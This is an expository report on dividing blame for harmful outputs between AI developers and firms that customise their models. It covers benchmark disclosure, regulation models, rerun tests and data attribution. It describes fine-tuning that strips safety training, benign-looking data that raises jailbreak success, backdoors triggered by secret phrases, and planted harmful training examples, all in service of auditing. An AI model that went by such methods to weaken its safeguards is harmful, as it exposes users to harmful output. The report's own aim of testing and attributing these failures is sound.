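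- **Test conditions.** These include the prompt, tools, temperature and scoring method, without which the customiser can't repeat the test.
- **Item-level results.** The customiser can pair these with its own model's answers, and can pick out the questions that most resemble its users' questions.
- **Notice of changes.** When OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench Professional score, a customer who had already read the card would have learned of it only by looking again.

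The developer, in turn, needs reports of failures seen in use. A useful report gives the model version, the instructions and documents supplied, the input, the output and what was wrong with it. It should also record how often the failure recurs and whether the base model fails in the same way. If it does, other customers are probably exposed to the failure too.

Developers and customisers both have reasons to withhold information. Published test questions can end up in training data, and a high score may then reflect memory instead of ability. A developer could publish results for some questions and keep the rest secret. Customisers may regard their instructions as trade secrets, and real failures often contain customers' private data. A customiser can sometimes avoid disclosing either by constructing an artificial case that triggers the same failure.

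Public reporting falls far short of what customisers need. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the outside testers had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so a customiser usually can't check a developer's score against anyone else's.

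### Records that could carry the results

Reuel and colleagues designed their Evaluation Cards to make such gaps visible. Each card combines a description of the benchmark, the settings and results of each test run, and details of the model. It also links a score to the exact part of the benchmark that produced it. In their example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced section of one benchmark, MATH-500. Readers can see which settings are missing, who reported the score and whether other reports conflict with it.

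The system assembles cards from public sources, because developers have often ignored earlier forms that they had to complete by hand. This makes adoption easier, but the cards can't include unpublished information, such as a customiser's private tests. They are therefore most useful for the developer's tests on the base model.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes BenchmarkCards, two-part forms that address whether a benchmark resembles the intended use. The benchmark's designer completes the first part once, and each practitioner completes the second part for a particular use. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues filled in an example for the medical trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues. An earlier, separate proposal is also called BenchmarkCards.

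| Question | Designer's answer | Does it hold in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases? | Three physicians wrote them and four reviewed them | No, patients write their own questions |
| Do the cases contain all the information needed? | Yes | Partly, since patients may leave things out or get them wrong |
| Does the model get one prompt or a conversation? | One prompt | No, patients have a conversation |
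| Is the model's output the final decision? | Yes | No, the patient decides |
| What does the test measure? | How often the model picks the right diagnosis or treatment | No, the result also depends on what patients do with the advice |

A practitioner can check the first three answers against a sample of real conversations. The last two depend on what people do after reading the output, so checking them requires a trial or another study of behaviour.

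The form shows where a benchmark differs from real use but not how much each difference affects the results. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues estimated these effects by going back to the trial data and changing one aspect of the test at a time. The models identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy when given the doctors' prompts. Accuracy fell to 83% when patients wrote a single prompt and to 64% when they had a conversation. People using the models reached 34%.

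A more realistic benchmark could therefore have captured about 31 of the 61 points lost. The researchers attribute the remaining 30 to people making the final decision. Changing the conditions in a different order could give different figures for prompts and conversations, but their total would still be 31.

The researchers filled in the practitioner's half after the trial, so their example doesn't show that a hospital would have spotted the problems beforehand. They recommend testing each doubtful assumption in stages before release. A customiser can use the card to judge how much weight to give the top row of the four-cell table, and can use the card's doubtful answers to find cases for the bottom row.

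A third proposal concerns fairness and covers more than test scores. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, divide the work between providers, who make a model available to others, and deployers, who build it into an application. They argue that nobody can specify a fair outcome for a general model without knowing its use. Instead, they specify what information each party should gather and disclose:

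- Providers should study how their development choices affect fairness and disclose whom they supply, or at least give outside researchers enough information to do such studies.
- Deployers should disclose information about their users and about how the system adapts to them. They should also examine the system's effects on decisions and on society as well as its outputs.

Speech recognition shows why both sets of results are necessary. Speech recognition systems make more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and a provider can measure that in the laboratory. If a court uses such a system for transcripts, the errors may enter the official record and influence a case, which the court can notice much more easily than the provider can.

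Disclosing who receives a model would also help providers notify customers of changes, because a provider can't warn customers it doesn't know about. A list of who receives each model is hard to keep when anyone can download it. Raman, Shen and colleagues also concede that disclosure can expose sensitive information and doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what is disclosed.

### When "test it yourself" leaves a test undone

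All three proposals rely on someone doing the tests. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had documented generative AI models on open platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub. The interviewees were often unsure who should test what.

One participant worked at a start-up that makes efficient language models. In his documentation, he told users who wanted to judge the model's quality to "re-check" it in their final use case. The company tested the uses its paying customers cared about, but ran standard benchmarks on its open models because it didn't know what people would do with them. This division of labour is reasonable and much like the one Hacker and Holweg propose.

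Another participant fine-tuned models. He accepted that a model might treat men and women differently but didn't report on it, because the training data was public and he thought its biases were already known. He also supposed that other people might be testing for this.

If developers with these two attitudes worked in the same supply chain, the first would leave the bias test to whoever adapted the model, and the second would assume that someone had already done it. A firm that then put the model into a product would find benchmark scores and perhaps a general warning about bias, but could not tell from them that nobody had run the test.

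Other interviews suggest why such gaps persist. A developer of models for creative writing left standard benchmarks out of his documentation because he knew of no good one for storytelling. He judged new versions by comparing their answers to the same prompt. Another said his team pasted the same disclaimer into every model card. A third had documented ethical issues at length but never received feedback on the section about bias and limitations. A developer who sees no sign that anyone reads such a section has little reason to keep testing for bias and limitations.

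The study can't show how often tests go undone. It has few participants, who volunteered to talk about documentation and so probably care about it more than most. It also doesn't follow any one model from its developer to its final users.

Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms alert customisers when a developer updates its documentation. They also suggest giving each party a named role. For example, the developer would document the training data, the fine-tuner would report tests for its field, and the deployer would monitor how the model is used and update the list of intended uses. Named roles would make it easier to see who had left out a test, but they wouldn't give anyone a reason to pay for the test.

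### Why a developer might do less

Economic models can show how one party's duties affect the other's effort. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) studies the developer of a general model and a specialist who adapts it for one field. The two first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then invests in the technology, and the specialist decides whether to improve it further. In one example, the developer brings performance to 21 and the specialist raises it to 25. They earn 25, and under the agreed 80-20 split the developer gets 20 and the specialist 5. A specialist can also free-ride by selling the model without improving it, or decline the deal.

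In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), they added a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The simplest version treats safety as a single number. The developer brings it to β₀ at a cost of c₀β₀², and the specialist raises it to β₁ at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)². The product earns rβ₁, of which the developer keeps a share δ. Without regulation, the most profitable choices are

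β₀ = δr / (2c₀) and β₁ = β₀ + (1 − δ)r / (2c₁).

If c₀, c₁ and r are all 1 and the firms split the revenue evenly, each contributes 0.25 and the product's safety is 0.50. A regulator would make the product slightly less safe by requiring the specialist alone to deliver safety of at least 0.49. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even without its help, so it can contribute nothing and save the whole cost. The specialist still makes a tiny profit by complying, so it does all the work and stops at 0.49.

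| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Product's safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, there is always some minimum below the unregulated level that makes the product less safe if it binds only the specialist and both firms receive a share of the revenue. In the example, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing to invest. A minimum just above 0.375 reduces safety the most, by a quarter. A minimum above 0.50 can't make the product less safe than having no rule, but the developer may still leave the specialist with most of the cost.

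Suitable rules that bind both the developer and the specialist can leave both firms better off. Without a rule, they might agree to invest more, but the specialist moves last and would profit by doing less than it promised. The developer can foresee this. A rule that holds both firms to their share makes the promise credible.

Yildirim (2026) reports in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* that *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work on 20 July 2026. That headline is broader than the theorem, which concerns rules that bind only the specialist. Laufer compares such a rule to one that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. He adds in his Fast Company Middle East article, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

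The result depends on the strong assumptions that the firms know each other's costs, always comply, and earn more when the product is safer. The model also leaves out any harm to the developer's reputation beyond this one product's revenue. Real developers serve many customers, including some whom no rule covers, so cutting back on safety could lose them business elsewhere. Laufer and colleagues did run an example with three specialists, and safety fell in two of the three fields when the rule bound only the specialists. None of this is evidence about what companies have done.

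The model also doesn't include tests, so applying it to testing is an analogy. It does suggest a risk in asking only customisers to test, because a developer can then save money by testing less, publishing less and telling everyone to check for themselves. In the model, the specialist can always pay to replace the developer's effort, but in practice only the developer can run some tests, such as those on a foundation model's internal activity.

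## Can rerunning the tests on the base model show what caused a harmful output?

A rerun can show whether a harmful output depends on the customisation, if the testers repeat it often enough and change nothing else. It is much weaker evidence of why the customisation had that effect. Under Hacker and Holweg's rule, someone with a copy of the base model runs it on the input that led to the harm, and responsibility depends on which of three outcomes follows.

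| Unmodified base model | Customised model | Responsible under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't fail, or not to a statistically significant extent | Fails | Customiser |
| Fails | Fails about as often | Developer |
| Fails | Fails more often | Possibly both |

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, report a failure that existed before customisation and then got worse. Attacks on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 succeeded 65.5% of the time on one safety benchmark before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model for ordinary tasks made it substantially less safe, even at a cautious setting.

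### The insurance chatbot

In Hacker and Holweg's insurance example, a firm adapts a base model using an insurer's past decisions, and the chatbot then treats some groups of applicants unfairly because the insurer's staff did so in those decisions. Hacker and Holweg hold the developer ultimately responsible if the base model also discriminates, and the firm that adapted it responsible if it doesn't.

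A single refusal can't show discrimination, because the insurer may have had a good reason to refuse that applicant. Testers can write pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, which suggests a minority background in one and a majority background in the other. A pair counts as a failure if the chatbot turns down only the minority applicant. Some failures will happen by chance, because the chatbot can give different answers to the same application. Testers should therefore count the pairs in which it turns down only the majority applicant too. If both kinds of pair are about equally common, the chatbot is erratic, but there is no evidence that it discriminates.

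Both models have to receive the same pairs. Hacker and Holweg ask for the same tests on both models in one passage, but in another they would clear the developer if the base model behaves well "under standard test conditions". The second rule is too generous, because a standard benchmark may not contain any insurance applications, and a model that discriminates only in that setting would then pass.

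### Why one rerun proves little

Suppose the customised chatbot fails on 2.4% of pairs, and the insurer tries one pair on the base model, which passes. A base model that failed just as often as the customised one would still pass 97.6% of the time, so the result is almost no evidence that the base model fails less often. A single failure would show that the base model can fail without the customisation, but not how often it does.

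Setting the temperature to zero makes the outputs more repeatable, but a harmful output that began with a less likely word may then never reappear.

The insurer needs many runs to estimate the two rates. Suppose it tries 1,000 pairs on each model and finds 3 failures with the base model and 24 with the customised one. Suppose also that neither model ever turns down only the majority applicant. The difference in failure rates, with its 95% interval, is

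0.024 − 0.003 ± 1.96 × √[(0.024 × 0.976 + 0.003 × 0.997) / 1,000] ≈ 0.021 ± 0.010.

The customisation therefore raised the failure rate by 2.1 percentage points, with an interval from about 1.1 to 3.1. The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The customised model failed eight times as often as the base model in the test, but this ratio is much less certain because the base model failed only three times. The true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 26.

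These numbers also show that the rule is ambiguous. Hacker and Holweg ask whether the base model's failure rate is statistically significant, but they don't say what to compare it with. If the comparison is with zero, even one genuine failure is enough, and both firms may be responsible. If the firms have agreed to tolerate a rate of up to 1%, the base model passes, because the 95% interval for its rate runs from about 0.06% to 0.9%. Only the customiser would then be responsible. The firms should agree on a tolerable rate and a number of runs before they test.

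The rates don't show what caused any one applicant's wrongful rejection either. If the customisation only added failures, about 21 of the 24 would not have occurred without it. If it also prevented the three that the base model would have produced, it caused all 24. An applicant whom the chatbot wrongly turned down can therefore say that the customisation probably caused the error, but not that it certainly did.

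A small test can easily clear a faulty base model. Suppose the developer tries only 100 pairs and finds no failures. If the base model's true rate were 2.4%, the same as the customised model's, the chance of that result would be

(1 − 0.024)^100 ≈ 0.09.

The customiser would therefore take the blame about one time in eleven for a fault that was already in the base model. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the base model would pass all 100 pairs about 74% of the time, and a tester would need about 1,000 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A developer that wants a clean result therefore has a reason to run a small test, so the customiser should ask how many runs there were before accepting the result.

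### What has to stay the same

The comparison assigns every difference between the two sets of runs to the customisation, so testers have to remove differences that have another source.

| Keep the same | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation and any retrieved passages or tool results | A new search may find a different page |
| The base model's exact version and reasoning setting | The provider may have changed the model without changing its name |
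| Temperature and other sampling settings | One model may produce unlikely answers more often |
| The prompt template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins | The model may handle the same words differently |
| The numerical precision of the weights | A compressed copy may be less safe than the original |
| Filters outside the model | A filter may hide one model's failures |
| The judge that scores the answers | Two judges may disagree about the same text |

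If a setting such as temperature is part of the customisation, testers should change it separately rather than along with everything else.

Test settings can matter a good deal. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models and tested them at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The Llama models gave harmful answers more often on average at the higher temperature, while temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Scores also varied between repeated tests of the same model, generally more for fine-tuned models than for base models. A customised model may therefore need more test runs than its base model.

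The researchers also repeated the fine-tuning, changing only the random seed, a number that controls chance choices during training. In the most extreme case, the resulting model's score for harmful answers was 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Testers investigating a real incident should therefore use the exact customised model involved, not a new copy trained in the same way. If they want to know whether the training data tends to cause the failure, they should train several copies and compare them.

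The base model may also have changed since the incident if testers reach it through an API. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked the probabilities that models assigned to possible next words at 189 API endpoints (addresses where customers can use a model), every hour for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 involved open-weight models, even though anyone can download a fixed copy of such a model. The changes were inferred from statistics, and two of the hosting companies declined to give details when asked. Still, the findings are a good reason to record the exact version of the model, and to keep a copy where the licence allows it.

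### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

The interval for 3 and 24 failures assumes that the insurer decided in advance to try 1,000 pairs. If it had checked after every 50 pairs and stopped at the first significant result, it would have been too likely to report a difference where none existed. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that allows repeated checking.

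The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the two models behave alike. Testers send the same prompt to the original and the changed model, and software scores each answer from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network, φ, trained only on earlier answers, sets the bet. The bettor starts with a wealth W of 1, and each prompt multiplies it:

W_new = W_old × [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε.

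Here b is the original model's score, b′ is the changed model's score, and ε is how much change the testers will tolerate. If the network has found a real difference, its bets tend to win and wealth grows. The testers stop and report a change when wealth reaches 20. If each winning bet multiplied wealth by 1.3, for example, 12 wins in a row would be enough. If the true difference is within the tolerance, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the testers check.

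Richter and colleagues tried this on three open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. They fine-tuned away each model's safety training and saved ten altered versions during the process. With up to 2,000 samples and no tolerance for change, the test detected a change in even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer samples for larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, the test wrongly reported a change less than 5% of the time.

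They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks. Average toxicity rose, although the training was not meant to affect it. They set the test's tolerance to the difference produced by changing only the original model's sampling settings, and the test still detected the fine-tuned versions. One version, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, differed more from the original than a model deliberately trained to refuse less did. They also compared Llama 3 with a stronger multilingual model on translation, and the test found a difference in nearly all repeats after only 100 samples.

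For the insurer's rates of 0.3% and 2.4%, the test would need roughly 350 pairs on average if it used the best bet from the start. In practice it would need more, because the network has to learn how to bet. The total could still be well below 1,000, which matters if each run is slow or has to be scored by a person.

Richter and colleagues point out that the test isn't designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. It also needs a reliable way to score the behaviour, which doesn't yet exist for some failures, such as deception. A positive result can also mean that the changed model is better, so testers have to look at the rates.

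Detecting a change doesn't show what caused it. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a related sequential method to monitor models in service. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to detect changes of any origin, including fine-tuning, compression and new system prompts. Customers can use such a monitor to decide when to investigate, but a new prompt and new weights could set off the same alarm.

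### Trying a second base model

The main objection to the rule is that the rerun removes the customisation but never varies the base model. The harmful output could disappear in the rerun even if a weakness in the base model had made an ordinary customisation dangerous. To check for such a weakness, testers would have to apply the same customisation to a different base model.

Suppose the insurer applies the same customisation to base model B, from another developer, and again tries 1,000 pairs on each version.

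| Base model | Before customisation | After customisation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 2.4% | 2.1 points |
| B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |

B's results show that this customisation can be almost harmless, although A's results alone suggest that the customiser is to blame for nearly the whole problem. The increase was 2.0 percentage points larger for A than for B (95% interval about 0.9 to 3.1), so A is clearly more sensitive to this customisation. This suggests that A is unusually sensitive, but with only two models tested, B could instead be unusually robust. Testing three or four more models would help settle which.

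The insurer could not have learned of A's sensitivity from the two system cards, because both models failed 0.3% of the time before customisation. The sensitivity appears only when someone customises the model. Before release, a developer could test for it by fine-tuning the model on a few typical datasets, then publish how much each failure rate rose.

An experiment in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) has almost exactly this design. It compared two versions of Llama 3 with different safety training. Before fine-tuning, none of the attacks in the test succeeded on either version. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, attacks succeeded 85.7% of the time on one version and 59.6% on the other. Under the simple rule, the customiser would be responsible for the entire failure in both cases. Yet about 26 percentage points of the larger figure depended on which version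 the customiser started with, so the developer's choices also affected the result. The customiser's test is still necessary, because attacks succeeded more than half the time even on the more resistant version.

Testers can easily give a second base model the same instructions and documents, but it's less clear what counts as the same fine-tuning. The same learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, may be low for one model and high for another. Testers could use identical settings or adjust them until both models do the insurer's job equally well, and these two approaches might lead to different conclusions. Some developers also don't let customers fine-tune their models at all.

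### Separating prompt, retrieval and fine-tuning

A customised product usually contains several changes, so comparing the whole product with the base model can't show which of them matters. An and colleagues' study of retrieval had this limitation because it added documents and an instruction together.

Suppose the insurer made three changes:

- It wrote instructions telling the chatbot to be brief and decisive.
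- It added a search tool that finds similar past applications and shows the model what staff decided.
- It fine-tuned the model on past decisions, with the names removed, which taught it to follow precedent closely.

Three changes give eight possible combinations. In each, the model receives the application and a plain request for a decision. The failure rates are invented.

| Instructions | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Failure rate |
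|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.3% |
| Yes | No | No | 0.3% |
| No | Yes | No | 0.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 0.4% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.4% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.4% |

Retrieval and fine-tuning do little harm separately but a lot together. When an applicant has a minority name, the search tool tends to find other applications from people with such names, many of which staff had refused. The base model gives these past decisions little weight, but the fine-tuned model copies them. An engineer who tested each change separately on the base model would have approved both.

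Asking what share of the increase each change caused is therefore misleading. Removing retrieval from the finished product lowers the failure rate by 1.9 points, removing fine-tuning lowers it by 2.0 and removing the instructions lowers it by 0.1. These reductions total 4.0 points, but the whole customisation raised the rate by only 2.1. If each change is instead added to the base model by itself, the effects total an increase of only 0.2 points.

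The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the 2.1 points by making the changes in every possible order and averaging how much each one contributes. It gives 1.05 points to fine-tuning, 1.00 to retrieval and 0.05 to the instructions. This split could help two suppliers who have to share a bill, but it is only a convention. For an engineer, the useful finding in this example is that removing either retrieval or fine-tuning would fix most of the problem.

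The number of tests grows quickly when testers try every combination of changes. Three changes make eight versions, or 8,000 pairs at 1,000 per version, and a second base model doubles that. Testers can run fewer tests by removing one change at a time from the finished product, much as xAI did with Grok's instructions. This catches failures that need two changes together. But if either of two changes can cause the failure alone, the failure remains when only one is removed, and testers may wrongly rule out both. They should therefore also add each change to the base model separately.

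*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar question about the stages of a model's training. It defines a stage's effect as the difference between the final model's behaviour and the behaviour it would have had without that stage's updates. The method estimates this difference without retraining the model, by adding up the estimated effects of each training step in the stage. Because the estimate is a sum, it can miss effects that arise only when several steps act together. The method covers only training, so the insurer would still need reruns to test the effects of its instructions and retrieval.

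### Must the fault be in the fine-tuning data?

Hacker and Holweg draw a stronger conclusion in the insurance example than the rerun justifies. They write that if the discrimination appears only in the modified model, the problem "must be in the fine-tuning data set".

There is good evidence that the data often matters. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the questions in two popular datasets, once with the original answers and once with answers the model had generated. The training process was the same, but the model's own answers led to far fewer harmful responses. The insurer could run a similar check by fine-tuning on the same applications with the base model's own decisions in place of the staff's. If the discrimination largely disappeared, the staff's decisions would be the likely cause.

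The choice of fine-tuning examples can also make a large difference. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment by He and colleagues, who looked for harmless examples that would push a model's weights in nearly the same direction as harmful ones. After fine-tuning on 100 of these, attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

However, the examples in such data that cause harm may look harmless. Fraser and colleagues report that He and colleagues found that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats tended to do the most damage. An insurer that searched its records for prejudiced decisions would miss such examples. Automatic screening may miss them too, since *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that harmless examples can escape toxicity detection entirely.

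The problem may also be something missing from the data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 for seven tasks, adding safety examples equal to 1% of the data. With the same task data, attacks succeeded on average 59.23% of the time when the researchers chose the safety examples at random, and 13.70% when they chose examples that addressed the model's particular weaknesses.

Even with identical data, the training settings can change the result. In a preliminary study, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three models at two learning rates, one ten times the other. All three models lost substantially more safety at the higher rate on most tasks. The higher rate also usually improved accuracy on the task, so a well-meaning firm could easily choose it. Earlier researchers had concluded that ordinary users were unlikely to create a harmful model by accident. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues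 suggest that those researchers used cautious learning rates and models that were already safer.

A harmful output from a customised model may not involve fine-tuning. In Hacker and Holweg's own maintenance example, an out-of-date manual causes a failure that appears only after customisation, and there is no fine-tuning data. Their claim about fine-tuning data fits a chatbot whose only important change is fine-tuning on biased records. It is wrong as a general rule, because instructions, retrieved documents, training settings or a combination of changes could also cause a failure that the base model doesn't show.

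The rerun supports a more modest conclusion, that something in the customisation raised the failure rate of this particular base model.

### What the simple rule is good for

There is still a good case for the simple rule. Comparing two existing models on 1,000 pairs means running 2,000 pairs in total, with no new training. If the insurer keeps the inputs and both models, the developer can repeat the test to check the result. Using a second base model or testing eight combinations would cost far more and give the firms more settings to dispute.

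The rerun also often gives the insurer enough information to decide what to do next. If the base model fails just as often, undoing the customisation won't help, and the insurer should report the fault and consider another model. If the base model almost never fails, removing the customisation will stop most of the harm, whether or not the base model was unusually sensitive. The insurer can remove it immediately and look for the detailed cause later.

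The customiser can reasonably be expected to have found many of these failures anyway. It chose the base model and had the finished product, so it could have run the comparison before release. A sensitive base model does not excuse a firm that never tested what it built. (What each firm owes in law is a separate question.)

It makes sense to start with the simple rerun and run a wider test only when there is a reason to doubt the answer. One reason would be an ordinary customisation that causes a surprisingly serious failure. Another would be reports of the same kind of failure from several of the developer's customers who made unrelated changes to the same base model. The developer is the firm most likely to receive all those reports, so it should compare them before blaming each customer separately.

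## What can weights, training records and stored models add to the comparison?

A rerun compares outputs, so it can show that customisation raised a failure rate but not what in the training caused the increase. Researchers have developed methods that look for the cause in a model's internal activity and training records. These methods can narrow the search a good deal, but few firms in a dispute have the access needed to use them. Like the rerun, they also work only if someone has kept the right model.

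### Tracing a behaviour to a stage of training

A model usually goes through pretraining, safety training and perhaps several rounds of fine-tuning. Zhang, Du and colleagues define the effect of stage S on the answer to input x as

τ = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ₋S),

where θ stands for the final weights, θ₋S for the weights that training would have produced without S, and γ for the model's performance. They measure performance by the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

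The sure way to find θ₋S is to train again without the stage, which is too expensive for a large model. Their method estimates the effect from records of the original training:

1. At every training step, software saves the gradient (the direction in which that step's data pushed the weights) and the internal state of the optimiser, the program that adjusts them.
2. For each step in the stage, the software calculates how far the step moved the weights.
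3. It estimates how every later step enlarged or shrank that movement.
4. It multiplies what is left at the end by the rate at which performance changes with the weights, then adds up the results for all the steps in the stage.

Suppose a model has a single weight, and one training step moved it by 0.05. If each later step shrinks that movement by a fifth, 0.05 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0054 remains after ten more steps. If performance rises by 3 for each unit of weight, the original step's effect on performance is about 0.016. Only the last multiplication depends on the question asked, so an investigator can reuse the rest for any number of harmful outputs.

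Zhang, Du and colleagues checked their estimates by retraining models without each stage. The table shows the correlation across test inputs between the estimated effects and those found by retraining, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising blonde hair in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
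| Detecting enlarged hearts in X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

These results are encouraging, but a high correlation doesn't mean the estimated effects are the right size. Estimates that were exactly half the true effect for every input would still have a correlation of 1 with the true effects. Two firms therefore couldn't safely use the estimates to divide blame between them.

The researchers also derive an upper limit on the error, and this limit grows exponentially with the number of training steps after the stage begins. Late stages should therefore be easier to judge. The photograph results fit this prediction, but in the X-ray test the last stage had the lowest correlation.

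It is unclear whether the method would work on a large commercial model. The largest model in the running-time tests had 410 million parameters, and fine-tuning changed fewer than 800,000 added parameters. Saving the records made this fine-tuning take 10–20% longer, but made the full training of small image models take three to six times as long. The formulas also assume stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whereas developers usually train large language models with other optimisers, such as Adam.

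The insurer may not need stage attribution. If fine-tuning was the last stage of training, the weights without it are those of the base model, and a rerun on the reference version measures the effect of fine-tuning directly. Stage attribution is useful when more training followed. For example, the insurer might have fine-tuned the model on past decisions and then again on its preferred tone, or the developer might want to know which of its own stages introduced a fault.

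### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Other methods look for the training examples that taught a model to misbehave. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* for OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They studied the model after a stage of training on 378,341 preference pairs. Each pair consists of an accepted and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the accepted one.

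The preference training had an unwanted side effect. The model still refused plain harmful requests, but it sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 prompts of this kind, with 100 answers to each, it gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time, up from close to zero before the training.

To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They fed both answers into the earlier version of the model and recorded the average internal activity for each. The difference is a list of numbers that describes the change from refusing to complying, and they averaged it over all the prompts to make a "probe". They then calculated the same kind of difference between the accepted and rejected answers in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of this difference matched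 the probe's.

Ranking all the pairs took 12 hours on one H100 AI chip, at an estimated cost of $30. An older gradient-based method would have cost about $320, and having a language model rate the toxicity of every answer would have cost about $500. In most of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. These pairs got into the data by accident, because the institute had collected answers from 20 models and used GPT-4o to grade them, and GPT-4o sometimes graded the harmful answer higher.

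A training pair can resemble a bad behaviour without having caused it, so Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and repeated the preference training. The table gives the rate of harmful answers after this retraining; the rate with the original data was 7.6%.

| Change to the data | 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 30,000 random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pairs | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers | 1.7% | 5.0% |

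The removal experiment is good evidence that the top-ranked pairs were a cause, because removing the same number of random pairs made little difference. The swap is harder to interpret, though it looks more impressive, because swapping random pairs also lowered the rate by more than a third. Small differences between runs probably mean little, since removing 12,000 random pairs gave a rate of 8.2% and the reported margins of error don't cover chance variation between training runs.

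The experiment implicates a group of 30,000 pairs, or 8% of the data, rather than any individual pair. Two other methods also worked better than the probe when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs. Removing pairs chosen by the probe's ranking lowered the rate to 5.1%, compared with 3.8% for the gradient method and 3.5% for toxicity ratings. A firm that has the training data but can't see inside the model can still use toxicity ratings.

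The fault in OLMo also shows how the simple rule about blame can go wrong. Customisers often tell a chatbot to keep its answers short. Xiao and Aranguri put the extra instruction in the user's message, but if a customiser's standing instruction had the same effect, the unmodified model would refuse the request and the customised one would sometimes comply. The customiser would then be blamed for a fault in the developer's preference data. Testers could catch this without access to the weights by giving the unmodified model the same request with several unrelated formatting instructions. If most of them cause failures, the fault is not specific to the customiser's wording.

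#### Finding examples that researchers planted

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tested a related method, representation gradient tracing, on fine-tuning data. This method also compares internal activity, but combines it with a gradient that describes how the activity would have to change for the model to begin its answer in a particular way. A fine-tuning example ranks high if its combination of activity and gradient closely matches that of the bad output.

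They mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 ordinary ones and fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Of the 100 examples their method ranked highest, 98–100% were planted, compared with about 43–56% for LESS, the gradient method that Xiao and Aranguri also tried. In another test, 100 of 1,000 examples contained a factual error, such as giving the symbol for silver as Na, and 88–98% of the top 100 were planted. The method can also highlight the words that matter most in an example, and in one case it highlighted the wrong symbol. It took 22 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model and about five hours for a 70-billion-parameter one.

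These scores measure how well the method finds planted examples, which is easier than explaining a real failure. Li and colleagues did show that the planted examples together changed the model's behaviour. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to nearly all the test requests after training on the mixed data and to about 0.5% after training on clean data. But the harmful examples were plainly different from the ordinary ones. The lists and mathematical answers in He and colleagues' study look harmless but can also damage a model's safeguards, so they would be a much harder test.

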